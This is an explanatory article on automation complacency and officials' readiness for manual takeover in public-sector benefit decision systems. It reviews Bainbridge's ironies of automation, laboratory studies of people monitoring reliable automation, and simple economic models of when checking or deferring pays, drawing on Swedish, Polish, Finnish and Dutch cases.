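# Automation complacency and readiness for manual takeover in public-sector decision systems

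## What is readiness for manual takeover?

Readiness for manual takeover is an official's or agency's current ability to notice when not to follow a decision system, and to decide the case properly without it. Public agencies have let computers decide individual cases since the 1970s. In Sweden, 13 agencies that answered a survey for the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them with no official involved, and none of that software used artificial intelligence. Other agencies use software that only scores a person or recommends an outcome, and an official makes the decision. Both kinds of agency rely on their staff to step in when the software is wrong or stops working.

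Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, describes how software can process a parent's claim for parental benefit. The software collects data from the application and other sources, looks for other Nav benefits that cover the same period, and checks whether anything is missing. Once the file is complete, the software compares the facts with the legal criteria, works out whether the parent qualifies and for how long, and produces the notice of decision. If the parent does not qualify, the software sometimes refuses the claim, wholly or in part, and otherwise alerts a caseworker.

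A person can enter this process at only a few points. A caseworker picks up the claim if the software sends an alert. The parent can ask for a caseworker to assess the application, object, or appeal. The agency can also have staff recheck a sample of finished decisions. If the software uses an old salary figure and grants too little, and the parent, busy with a newborn, does not check the sum, nobody at the agency has a reason to open the file unless it is in the sample.

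### The four parts of readiness

Suppose a caseworker opens a benefit file in which the software has used last year's salary. To correct the amount, she has to notice the error and know what the parent earns now and which income the law counts. She also needs enough practice to work out the amount from the papers without relying on the software's figure, and the time and authority to depart from it. If any of these is missing, the wrong amount probably stands. A clerk who spots the old salary but has never worked out a benefit by hand can only pass the file to someone else, and an expert with three minutes per file may never reach the payslip.

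Authority to override is the part of readiness that agencies most easily grant only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override made overriding harder in practice. It adds that managers in some offices discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from above.

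Sterz and colleagues (2024), a group of philosophers and computer scientists, give a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power over it, epistemic access (adequate knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds roughly to authority, and epistemic access to knowledge of the case. Their list has no separate entry for practice, which matters because someone may have the file, the rulebook and an override button and still be unable to decide a hard claim well. But it does include intentions, which the four parts leave out and which matter because an official may be fully able to take over and not care to.

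The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, has items for all four parts. These cover whether the institution plants simulated anomalies to keep operators attentive, keeps an up-to-date record of the skills each role requires, periodically tests operators' decisions without the system's support, and caps their workload. The checklist also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal.

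### One case or the whole caseload

Taking over a single case and taking over from the entire system pose different problems. In a case-level takeover, an official rejects or replaces the system's output in one case. In a system-level takeover, the agency handles its caseload by hand because the system has failed or the agency has withdrawn it.

An agency can be able to handle individual cases well but unable to take over the whole caseload, or the reverse. In an office that receives 100,000 claims a month, of which software settles 80,000, caseworkers may be excellent at handling the other 20,000. If the software goes down, they face five times as many claims as the office has staffed for. The work grows somewhat less than fivefold, since software usually takes the simple claims, but individual skill can't make up the difference. Poland's job centres had the opposite problem. Many of their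 advisers could not in practice correct the algorithm that assigned support to job seekers. But the centres could presumably manage the caseload without it, since they had done so before 2014 and had to do so again after 2019.

Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, automates about 20 percent of its decisions and plans to automate about 80 percent under a new system, according to *Clear News* (2026), a translated bulletin of easy-language Finnish news in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive. Kela plans the first wider deployment for the second half of 2027. In *Background, solutions and data security of the Eepos programme*, it says it is reforming partly because it expects to have fewer qualified employees, and it promises contingency plans that will secure at least a minimum level of social security in all circumstances. Such plans are sensible, but a minimum level is less than the full caseload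 decided properly, and Kela expects to be short of the staff who would make those decisions.

Sweden has experienced some of this strain without a breakdown. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its Social Insurance Agency departed extensively from its own procedure for setting the income on which benefits depend, and it continued to do so for years afterwards because its funds were limited. According to *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026), another report by the Swedish National Audit Office, this raised the risk of basing decisions on wrong information and led to more reassessments.

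### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The standard account of why manual takeover goes badly is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which predates most public-sector decision systems. The paper discusses chemical plants and flight decks, and its argument draws on other people's studies rather than a new experiment.

Readiness for manual takeover starts with the tasks that designers leave to the operator. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate every task they can specify, which leaves the operator an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

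Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. The operator also takes over when something has probably gone wrong and controlling the plant requires more than ordinary skill.

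Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, experience that their successors would never have had. Operators also need shorter-lived knowledge of what the plant is doing right now. On manual plants, they came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but someone called to the controls by an alarm has to act without it.

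Bainbridge thought monitoring an automated plant was harder than it looks. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for only about half an hour, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and more accurately than the operator, on more variables, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners thought inadequate.

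Automation leaves people to monitor the system and take over when needed, but removes the daily work that kept them able to do both. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the largest investment in training, which is a problem for anyone counting on automation to save money.

### From the control room to the benefits office

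In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors*, most of them about people who control technical systems, often in emergencies. They concluded that the findings do not transfer directly to office work, which includes claims handling. They judged that office workers have the same need to understand the automation and to have some trust in it. They also thought that seeing the whole process is harder in offices, where the division of labour already limits each worker's view. These propositions are drawn from research in other settings, and the reviewers call for studies to test them.

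Bainbridge's argument about hand control and timing does not apply to benefit claims, and most of what she wrote about speed does not apply to a single claim. A claim seldom needs a response within seconds. The caseworker can read the file, phone the employer and decide the next day, and Bainbridge herself observed that people free of time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Even the task she called impossible, checking the computer's decisions, is possible on a small scale, because an official with an hour to spare can recalculate one benefit and compare the results. The official cannot do this for every claim, and once the whole system is down, time pressure returns because a backlog of people are waiting for money.

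In public-sector decision systems too, staff forget how to do the work by hand, and their successors have never done it that way. Vu and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people who have lost the ability to take over depend on the automation even more.

Errors are harder to notice in a benefits office than in an industrial plant. A badly run plant drifts off target and the gauges show it, whereas a wrong benefit decision looks exactly like a right one. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and benefit systems often do not. The Swedish audit of 2026 estimated that about 40,000 cases a year end in underpayment because the income on file is out of date. Many applicants confirm the old figure even when it is wrong, and the agency makes only limited checks. There are roughly nine million such income decisions a year and most are about right, so an official who checked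 a random handful would probably find nothing wrong. An error of this kind can stay in a file for months, and the official who might have learned from it never hears about it.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than some standard requires, so that the reviewer misses its failures or notices them late. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency where people have other tasks competing for their attention, as most caseworkers do. Automation bias means relying on the system's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence, as when an official sees "not eligible" on the screen and does not look for the document that would show the applicant is eligible.

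Vigilance decrement is the decline in how well a person detects rare signals as a watch goes on, and it affects even people who are trying hard. The out-of-the-loop problem arises when someone who has only been supervising must suddenly act without an up-to-date understanding of the situation, and perhaps without the necessary skill. Skill erosion is the decline in a person's or organisation's ability to do a task that software now does.

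Writers often don't distinguish between reduced awareness of the situation and lost ability. Vu and colleagues, for instance, use "skill decay" for both. The difference matters in a benefits office, where an official who is out of touch with a case can catch up by reading the file, but one who has forgotten how to decide such cases will still not know what to do.

### Four arrangements in government

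How much an official uses her readiness from day to day depends on where the agency has placed her in the decision process. Agencies commonly use four arrangements, and many combine them.

| Arrangement | What brings an error to light | Parts of readiness in use |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to an official | The official, in each case | All four, before the decision takes effect |
| Automatic approval with referral of exceptions | Selection rules written in advance | Knowledge, practice, time and authority; noticing only within the referred cases |
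| Automatic decision with later sampling | A reviewer who checks some finished cases | Noticing, knowledge and practice, with time to check and authority to reopen the case |
| Automatic decision with appeal only | The person affected | Knowledge, practice, time and authority, in appealed cases only |

Systems that advise an official, as in the Polish job centres, demand the most of that official. Agencies are also most likely to regard these systems as not automated, because a person signs the decision. The EDPS, however, considers the process effectively automated if officials accept the output mainly because a machine produced it. It says that where officials rely heavily on recommendations, the agency should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

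When software refers cases to officials, it does most of the noticing for them. *Automated decision-making* (2024), from Finland's KEHA Centre, describes this process for the statements that unemployment-benefit payers rely on. Staff write rules in advance that pick out cases for an official, for example when what a jobseeker declares does not match other information the authorities hold. An official also receives any statement that a jobseeker volunteers when given the chance to be heard. Officials therefore see irregular cases regularly, which keeps part of their skill in use, but they see few ordinary cases for comparison and never see errors that no rule anticipated.

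Checking a sample of decisions afterwards can catch such errors, but the 2020 Swedish audit, which looked closely at three agencies, found that they monitored their fully automated decisions only to a limited extent. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent of decision logs as an example sampling rate. For nine million decisions a year, that would mean 900,000 files, so a large benefits agency would have to check a far smaller share and select it carefully.

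Relying on appeals requires the least from the agency's staff. Kela awards child benefit automatically, and automatically refuses some social assistance claims when the applicant has sent no bank statements. It can also issue a proposed decision on student aid that becomes final unless the student asks for a review. Officials who handle appeals still need to know the rules and be able to decide cases, but claimants have to notice the errors, and they may know very little about the law even if they know their own circumstances well. Appeals would have been a weak safeguard in the Swedish income cases, because many of the people who needed to complain had confirmed the outdated figure themselves.

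## What did experiments show about people monitoring reliable automation?

Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how poorly people monitor an automated process. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, doing three tasks at once. They steered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to replace what the engines burned, and watched the engine gauges for abnormal readings. Software normally reset a faulty gauge, but when it failed to, the participant had to step in.

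The software corrected either 14 (about 88 percent) or nine (about 56 percent) of the 16 gauge faults in every ten minutes. For some participants the rate stayed the same throughout, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants with the switching software caught 82 percent of the faults it missed, compared with 33 percent for those with the constant software. The difference appeared after only about 20 minutes.

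Constant low reliability harmed monitoring roughly as much as constant high reliability. This is odd, because people have little reason to trust software that fails on seven faults out of 16, yet they stopped catching its failures too. In this experiment, whether reliability stayed constant seems to have mattered more than how high it was.

By a rough calculation, if participants with the better constant-reliability software caught a third of its failures, about 1.3 of every 16 faults went uncorrected. The switching software failed more than twice as often, but people were still watching it, so only about 0.8 of every 16 faults went uncorrected.

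In a second experiment, participants only monitored the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure, however reliable the software was. This suggests that the earlier misses happened because steering and managing fuel competed for attention. Boredom or poor eyesight would have caused at least as many misses in the second experiment, since the job was duller and the gauges were no easier to read.

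In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey later treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of attention shifting away from the automated task or from the evidence behind its output. How far it shifts depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Their model also includes a feedback loop: someone who looks away and notices no bad consequence, even if there was one, has a little less reason to look next time.

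### An experiment that found no effect

Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for the same effect four years earlier and mostly failed to find it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students looked for pairs on the same path at the same altitude. Half had a computer aid that flagged 22 of the 24 such pairs, missing one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

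The researchers expected students with the aid to miss more of these two conflicts than students who had searched by hand throughout. Students with the aid caught 35 of 40, compared with 36 of 40 for those without it.

The researchers suspected that the aided students kept trying because they had been told that backing up the computer was an important part of their job. The layout of the task probably helped too, because students also had to spot aircraft whose altitude reading had changed to three Xs, which kept them reading the numbers that would reveal a missed conflict. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, the steering and fuel tasks drew people's attention away from the gauges. An official whose other duties involve the same documents may be better placed to notice an error than one whose other duties are on the phone.

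The experiment had only two failures per student, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Its result still fits the 1993 single-task result and counts against any claim that reliable automation makes people inattentive regardless of what else they are doing.

The radar study also distinguished errors that are visible at a glance from errors that a person has to work out. The students found the three Xs as quickly at the end of the two hours as at the beginning. Two aircraft at the same altitude are harder to find, because the student has to compare numbers across the screen. Without the aid, the average time to find them rose from about 20 seconds in the first hour to about 30 in the second. A benefit wrongly based on last year's salary is also an error that a person has to work out.

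### When failures are rare

Even at its better setting, the 1993 software failed 12 times an hour, which would be unacceptable in a benefits system. In a study published in 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore made the automation fail only once in a session. Many participants who were also steering and managing fuel missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late in the session than early.

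In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, missing one target and reporting another that was not there. Only 34 percent of participants caught the miss, while 67 percent caught the false alarm.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found a similar gap. Its 96 participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. This makes sense because a false alarm draws attention. In a benefits office, a reviewer would see a valid claim that the software flagged by mistake, but nothing would prompt a reviewer to check an incorrect claim that the software paid without flagging.

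The 2019 experiment also provides some of the best evidence against a simple link between reliability and complacency. Each participant watched three automated displays side by side, which were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable. Participants looked at all three about equally and caught failures at about the same rate on each, though they performed worse under a heavier workload. Perhaps people who see several systems together find it hard to track the reliability of each, whereas someone who spends two hours with one system gets used to it. An agency should not assume that officials will check its weaker software more closely than its better software.

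Rarity can also cause people to miss targets when no automation is involved. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators, who label material for AI systems, missed more targets the rarer the targets were. In one experiment, when a tenth of the items were targets, the average annotator missed 51.1 percent of them. Pooling more annotators' judgements did not reduce the misses in that condition, because typically more than half of the annotators had made the same mistake. So some of what looks like complacency may just be an effect of searching for rare things.

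The failure rate can't fully explain why people missed failures. Parasuraman and colleagues compared people during periods when the software failed equally often, and those whose software had stayed equally reliable throughout still caught fewer failures than those whose software had recently been less reliable.

### Where people were looking

The 1993 experimenters had only informal video observations of where participants looked, and these showed no major differences between the groups. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004). Participants had ten seconds to notice each failure. If they missed it, the gauge reset itself and they were not told.

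Again, people whose software was consistently highly reliable caught the fewest failures. They did worse than the switching groups even during periods when the failure rates matched. They also went longest between looks at the gauges, and across the experiment, longer gaps correlated with catching fewer failures (r = −0.57).

In Bagheri and Jamieson's study, people with constant but unreliable software did about as well as the switching groups, whereas the equivalent group in 1993 had done badly. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed from the original, since they could not obtain every detail of it. Their result is more intuitive, but six people in each group are too few to settle the matter.

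In the group with constant, reliable software, the gaps between looks grew for the first half-hour and then shrank towards those of the other groups, although the software was as reliable as before. If good automation were gradually making these participants complacent, they should have looked less and less often. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore declined to call them complacent, and agreed with the psychologist Neville Moray that missed failures alone do not prove that someone looked too rarely.

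They also found no significant difference between the groups in steering or fuel management. If people shifted attention from the gauges to the other tasks, one might expect them to do better on those tasks. There was no clear sign of that, although the groups were again small. The eye data support the idea that attention moved, but provide less evidence of what people gained from it.

People monitored an automated display poorly even when it was placed where they were already looking. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre, and monitoring was still poor. In the same year, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the steering display itself and found the same effect. Participants could hardly steer without having the gauges in view, so they must have been looking at them without taking them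 in. Bainbridge had already complained that operators can copy readings into a log without taking them in. An agency's record of which documents an official opened, or how long a file stayed on the screen, is therefore weak evidence that the official considered the contents.

### Experienced people and practice

Experienced professionals also missed problems when using automation, not just students with little at stake in a simulator. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested fully qualified, experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned them of aircraft on a collision course. When the aid worked, controllers performed better and found the work less demanding. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. Controllers who missed the conflict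 had looked at the radar display less often, which fits the attention account.

This result is more serious than the one from 1993 because the baseline is skilled people doing their own job unaided. The same kind of aid that made controllers miss one conflict had helped them with the rest, so whether they were better off overall depends on how often the aid fails and how bad a missed failure is.

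Pilots also showed the effect. The 2010 review found complacency among both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants did adjust how often they looked as the sessions went on, without being told to, but the differences between the groups in failures caught did not clearly narrow. People who spend more hours with a system that works learn to use it smoothly but get little practice at catching its errors. Training that deliberately exposes them to failures does provide that practice.

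The review found, however, that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second official who looks at the same recommendation may therefore not judge the case independently.

### Does the first failure do the most damage?

The evidence is mixed on whether people handle automation failures better once they have seen the system fail. Many researchers have thought that people do worst on the first failure after a long reliable run and then recover. If they are right, an agency could correct much of the problem by letting officials see one error.

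In Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, when the aid missed its first conflict, students who had been relying on it took 28 seconds to notice, while students without it took 14. At the second missed conflict, the times were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap closed mainly because the students without the aid had slowed down. Every student in both groups noticed the first conflict the aid missed, and all the failures to notice came at the second.

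Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure study supports the same conclusion, since people caught an early failure more often than a late one. The cause could be tiredness or the longer period of reliable operation before the late failure. These are hard to separate because both increase over the session.

A first failure may also affect people less than one would hope. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving experiment with 20 people in each group, trust dropped after the automation first failed, but it was rising again within ten seconds of the end of the second failure. An official who finds one wrong calculation may well return to old habits within days, though nobody has shown this with case files.

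### Trust is a poor guide to monitoring

A questionnaire about trust would not reliably identify an agency's complacent reviewers, because trust only partly predicts how well people monitor automation. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people watch simulated aircraft displays over three sessions and found that those who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less well. Bagheri and Jamieson found the same tendency, with a correlation of −0.39 between trust and the share of failures caught. Squaring that correlation shows that trust accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in catches, while the time between looks accounted for about a third.

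Even 15 percent may overstate how well the questionnaire works, because the researchers measured the same 24 people repeatedly and the observations are therefore not independent. Average trust also did not differ significantly between the groups, although one group caught far fewer failures than the others. The test had little power to find a difference, but if the questionnaire could not distinguish the worst monitors from the rest in an experiment designed to separate them, it will not do much better in an office.

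Missing an automated system's failures can also increase trust in it. In Sibley and colleagues' study, trust fell among participants who noticed the automation's failures and rose among those who did not. People who miss errors have good reason to think the system is working well. High trust among officials could therefore mean either that the software is good or that they are missing its mistakes, and finding out which would require measuring the share of mistakes they catch.

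### From gauges to case files

These findings all come from people who watched displays for an hour or two, whereas a caseworker reads documents for years. Some of these differences could make complacency more likely among caseworkers, while others could make it less likely.

Caseworkers have far longer than ten seconds to catch an error, but each check is more work. Reading a gauge takes a glance, while checking an income figure may take several minutes and a phone call. People skip checks that require effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The task is much closer to office work than a flight simulator is, and the result suggests that the problem could be worse with files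 than with gauges.

Failure rates differ even more. In the high-reliability condition of the 1993 experiment, a participant encountered 24 failures in two hours. For the Swedish income decisions, the auditors' estimate works out at about one underpayment in 225. An official checking these decisions at random would have to go through about 5,400 to encounter 24 underpayments, which at ten minutes each would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Nobody has run a laboratory experiment that long. The single-failure studies give some reason to expect that people would catch even less, but extrapolating from 40 minutes to five months is a guess.

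Officials may also care more about their decisions than experimental participants do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) grouped studies of AI-supported decisions by type of participant. Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether an offender would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks like those in their own jobs, and four such studies found none. This is a reason to doubt that laboratory percentages apply to a benefits office. The concern about complacency remains, however, because Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were specialists at their own task, and their jobs included competing demands that a short study of expert judgement may leave out.

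The effect of competing demands transfers most convincingly to public-sector work. A caseworker with a queue of applicants, a phone and a monthly target is like the participants who had three tasks. A reviewer who only checks decisions is closer to the participants who only watched the gauges, although the automation in the experiment failed far more often than the reviewer's system does.

Recent work on AI has not filled the time gap. Users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the agent, and did other things while it worked. These accounts of their own work match the 1993 pattern, but interviews can't show how many errors the users missed.

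*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* reports the recent experiment that most closely resembles a long run of correct output followed by a mistake. In it, 22 people took repeated drives in a car whose partial automation worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. Their trust rose a little over the early drives and then levelled off. When the automation failed, 19 of the 22 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign too fast. Eight of those 19 came within a second and a half of hitting an obstacle, and two drivers in the experiment hit it. These drivers had used the system for only a handful of sessions, whereas a claims official may have seen months of correct output. The obstacle was also in plain view.

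## Is it rational to stop checking a system that is usually right?

An official who has seen months of correct output has good reason to expect the next decision to be correct, and she has other work to do. People who missed failures in the laboratory may therefore sometimes have been using their attention sensibly. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They held that to show someone was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer with the same tasks would look at the automated process, and then find that the person looked less often.

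Even an operator who monitors a system as well as possible will miss some faults. Suppose a faulty gauge resets itself after ten seconds, and the operator, who has other tasks, checks it every 30 seconds. She will catch about a third of the faults. If checking more often would do more damage to her other tasks than it would prevent at the gauge, she is monitoring as well as anyone could, and the misses come from the design of the job. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

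By this standard, the 1993 flight-simulator experiment found poor detection but did not establish complacency, because the experimenters had not worked out how often participants should look. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply that benchmark in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the simulator's tasks and used these penalties to define the best pattern of looking and assess how efficient each participant's pattern was.

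The best pattern of looking at the gauges was the same however reliable the software was, although one would expect reliable software to need fewer looks. This may be because the gauges went wrong equally often in every condition, and in a common theory of instrument monitoring, the rate of looking depends on how quickly a reading can change.

When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people whose software was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson took as evidence against complacency. The improvement looks more like people learning an unfamiliar job. It doesn't show that they monitored well, and it is little evidence about caseworkers who learned their job years ago.

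### When a check pays

In a benefits office, the reviewer has to decide whether to open the file at all. A simple model compares what she can expect to achieve by checking with what the check costs. A check pays when

error rate × catch rate × harm avoided > cost of the check.

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers detect. Harm and the effort of checking must be measured in the same unit, such as staff time. An agency that values the harm from a wrong decision at 600 minutes would give up ten hours of work to prevent one.

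Suppose the software gets 2 percent of decisions wrong, a reviewer who checks catches 60 percent of the errors, and each error she catches avoids harm worth 600 minutes. The expected benefit of one check is 0.02 × 0.6 × 600 = 7.2 minutes, so a check that takes six minutes is only just worth making.

The reviewer may see it differently, because she doesn't miss her own rent when someone else's benefit is too low. She may care about the claimant, and she may have to redo the work if the error is discovered. Suppose these concerns amount to a quarter of the harm. Then the check is worth 1.8 minutes to her but takes six, so she skips it, even if she is neither lazy nor overestimates the software.

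With these figures, the agency wants the reviewer to check whenever the error rate is above about 1.7 percent, but she wants to check only when it is above about 6.7 percent. If the software once got 8 percent of decisions wrong, she would have gained 7.2 minutes from each check and checked willingly. When the error rate falls to 2 percent, she stops checking, although the agency still wants her to. The agency may well blame the missed errors on a decline in her attitude, even though nothing about her has changed.

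If the error rate is below 1.7 percent, checking every file is not worthwhile for the agency either. The Swedish rate was about one underpayment in 225 income decisions. At that rate, with the same catch rate and a six-minute check, catching an underpayment would have to be worth about 2,250 minutes of staff time, or more than 37 hours, to justify checking every file.

But an average error rate can hide large differences between files. Suppose that a tenth of the claimants have recently changed jobs, and the software gets 11 percent of their cases wrong, compared with 1 percent of the others. The average is still 2 percent. Checking the file of someone who has changed jobs is worth 39.6 minutes to the agency and 9.9 to the reviewer, so both want it done. Checking any other file is worth only 3.6 minutes to the agency and 0.9 to the reviewer, which is too little for either to want it. If the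 agency can tell which files are risky, much of the conflict between its interests and the reviewer's disappears, and a reviewer who skips the other nine files in ten may be right to do so.

The model leaves out correct decisions that a reviewer changes by mistake. Counting them would make checking less attractive. The model also treats the catch rate as fixed, although reviewers who seldom check may become worse at catching errors.

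### Why a better-informed person still defers

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a related rule for someone who receives advice from an AI system and can either accept it or work out the answer herself. If she wants the best result for herself, she accepts the advice when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

P_AI is the probability that the advice is correct, and P_H is the probability that she would be correct if she worked out the answer herself. Gamma (γ) is her reward for a correct final decision, beta (β) is her penalty for a wrong one, and lambda (λ) is the time or mental effort this work takes her.

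The rule follows from comparing her expected results when she works out the answer herself and when she accepts the advice. Being right rather than wrong is worth γ + β to her, because she gains the reward and avoids the penalty. Working out the answer raises her chance of being right by P_H − P_AI, so it gains her (P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β) on average. If that is no more than λ, she may as well accept the advice.

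Suppose an official would decide 90 percent of a certain kind of case correctly, while the software gets 82 percent right. She gains six points for a correct decision, loses four for a wrong one, and loses one for working out the answer herself. She defers to the software because its accuracy is above the threshold of 0.90 − 1/10 = 0.80. She averages 4.2 points by accepting its answers and 4.0 by deciding the cases herself. She knows that over a hundred such cases, claimants will receive about eight more wrong decisions than if she had done the work.

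Higher stakes would change her mind. If the reward and the penalty both doubled, the threshold would rise to 0.85 and she would do the work. Better information about the software would make no difference, since she already knows all the probabilities. Holstein and colleagues note that the tendency to favour the software disappears completely only when the work takes no effort.

They call this tilt a misalignment, which is too strong a word for a public agency. The time an official spends checking one claim is taken from the agency's other work and from the people waiting behind this claimant. If the ten points between a right and a wrong decision reflect everything at stake, including the claimant's rent, then she makes better use of her hour by deferring to the system. The incentive is wrong only if ten points is too small a difference, as it probably is when someone else suffers most of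 the harm.

Their remedy is a bonus, θ (theta), which the person receives only if she solves a case herself and gets it right. A bonus of λ/P_H, or about 1.1 points in the example, exactly offsets the effort, so she defers only when the software is at least as accurate as she is. In their experiment, a bonus confined to cases where the AI was unsure reduced overreliance, while one available on every case encouraged people to game it. A short-staffed agency might not want to remove the tilt toward deferring altogether, because its officials would spend hours on cases where they were barely more accurate than the software.

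### Stronger software and less effort

Holstein and colleagues give the person two options, but most officials can also do part of the work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets effort vary by degrees. In its model, output depends on total input x = e + h(s, a), where e is the worker's effort and h(s, a) is the combined contribution of her skill s and the AI assistance a. More input brings more output, but each further unit adds no more than the one before, and usually less. Each unit of effort places the same burden on the worker.

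The worker adds effort until the extra output no longer outweighs the burden of another unit. Skill and assistance count towards the same total input as effort, so the more they contribute, the less effort she adds. She adds none if they already contribute so much that more effort would not be worthwhile. In the paper's notation, this happens when p′(h(s, a)) ≤ γ, where h(s, a) is the combined input from skill and assistance, p′ is the extra output from one more unit of input, and γ is the burden of one unit of effort.

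If the software is reliable, a worker who does less because the software does more doesn't reduce output. Suppose output is 20x − x², where x is the combined input of the worker and the software, up to ten. The worker adds effort only while it raises output by more than four per unit, so she stops when total input reaches eight. If the software reliably supplies five, she adds three. If it reliably supplies eight, she adds nothing. Output is 96 in both cases.

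Unreliable software is different. Suppose it works nine times in ten and otherwise contributes nothing, and the worker has to choose her effort before she knows whether it will work. For simplicity, assume her skill adds nothing of its own.

| Input from the software when it works | Worker's effort | Output when it works | Output when it fails | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
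| 5 | 3.5 | 98 | 58 | 94 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 99 | 15 | 90 |

Average output is lower in the last row than in the row above, even though the software is better and fails no more often. The worker relies on it more, so each failure does more damage. She is still better off, because she saves more in effort than she loses in output. Aouad and colleagues prove that such a decline can occur when the returns to input diminish at an accelerating rate, as they do in this example, and that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

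Their model concerns work such as writing or programming, where a person adds to what the AI has produced. A benefit decision is closer to right or wrong, but gathering the evidence and drafting the reasons for it are the kind of work the model describes. An agency that buys a more capable assistant with the same failure rate should not assume that its officials' work will improve.

### Making disagreement expensive

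Agencies' own rules can give staff further reason to go along with the software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use to assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that encode the written law, and the municipality stresses in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make that decision. They may be short of time, and if they depart from Avola's recommendation, they have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check.

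The paperwork alone may not do much to discourage checking. In the earlier example, the reviewer finds an error in 1.2 percent of the files she checks. If each error required half an hour of writing, that would add an average of about 0.4 minutes per check. The burden falls later, when she has read the file and suspects, but isn't sure, that the tool is wrong. She can then agree with the tool and close the case, or spend half an hour justifying her doubt in writing.

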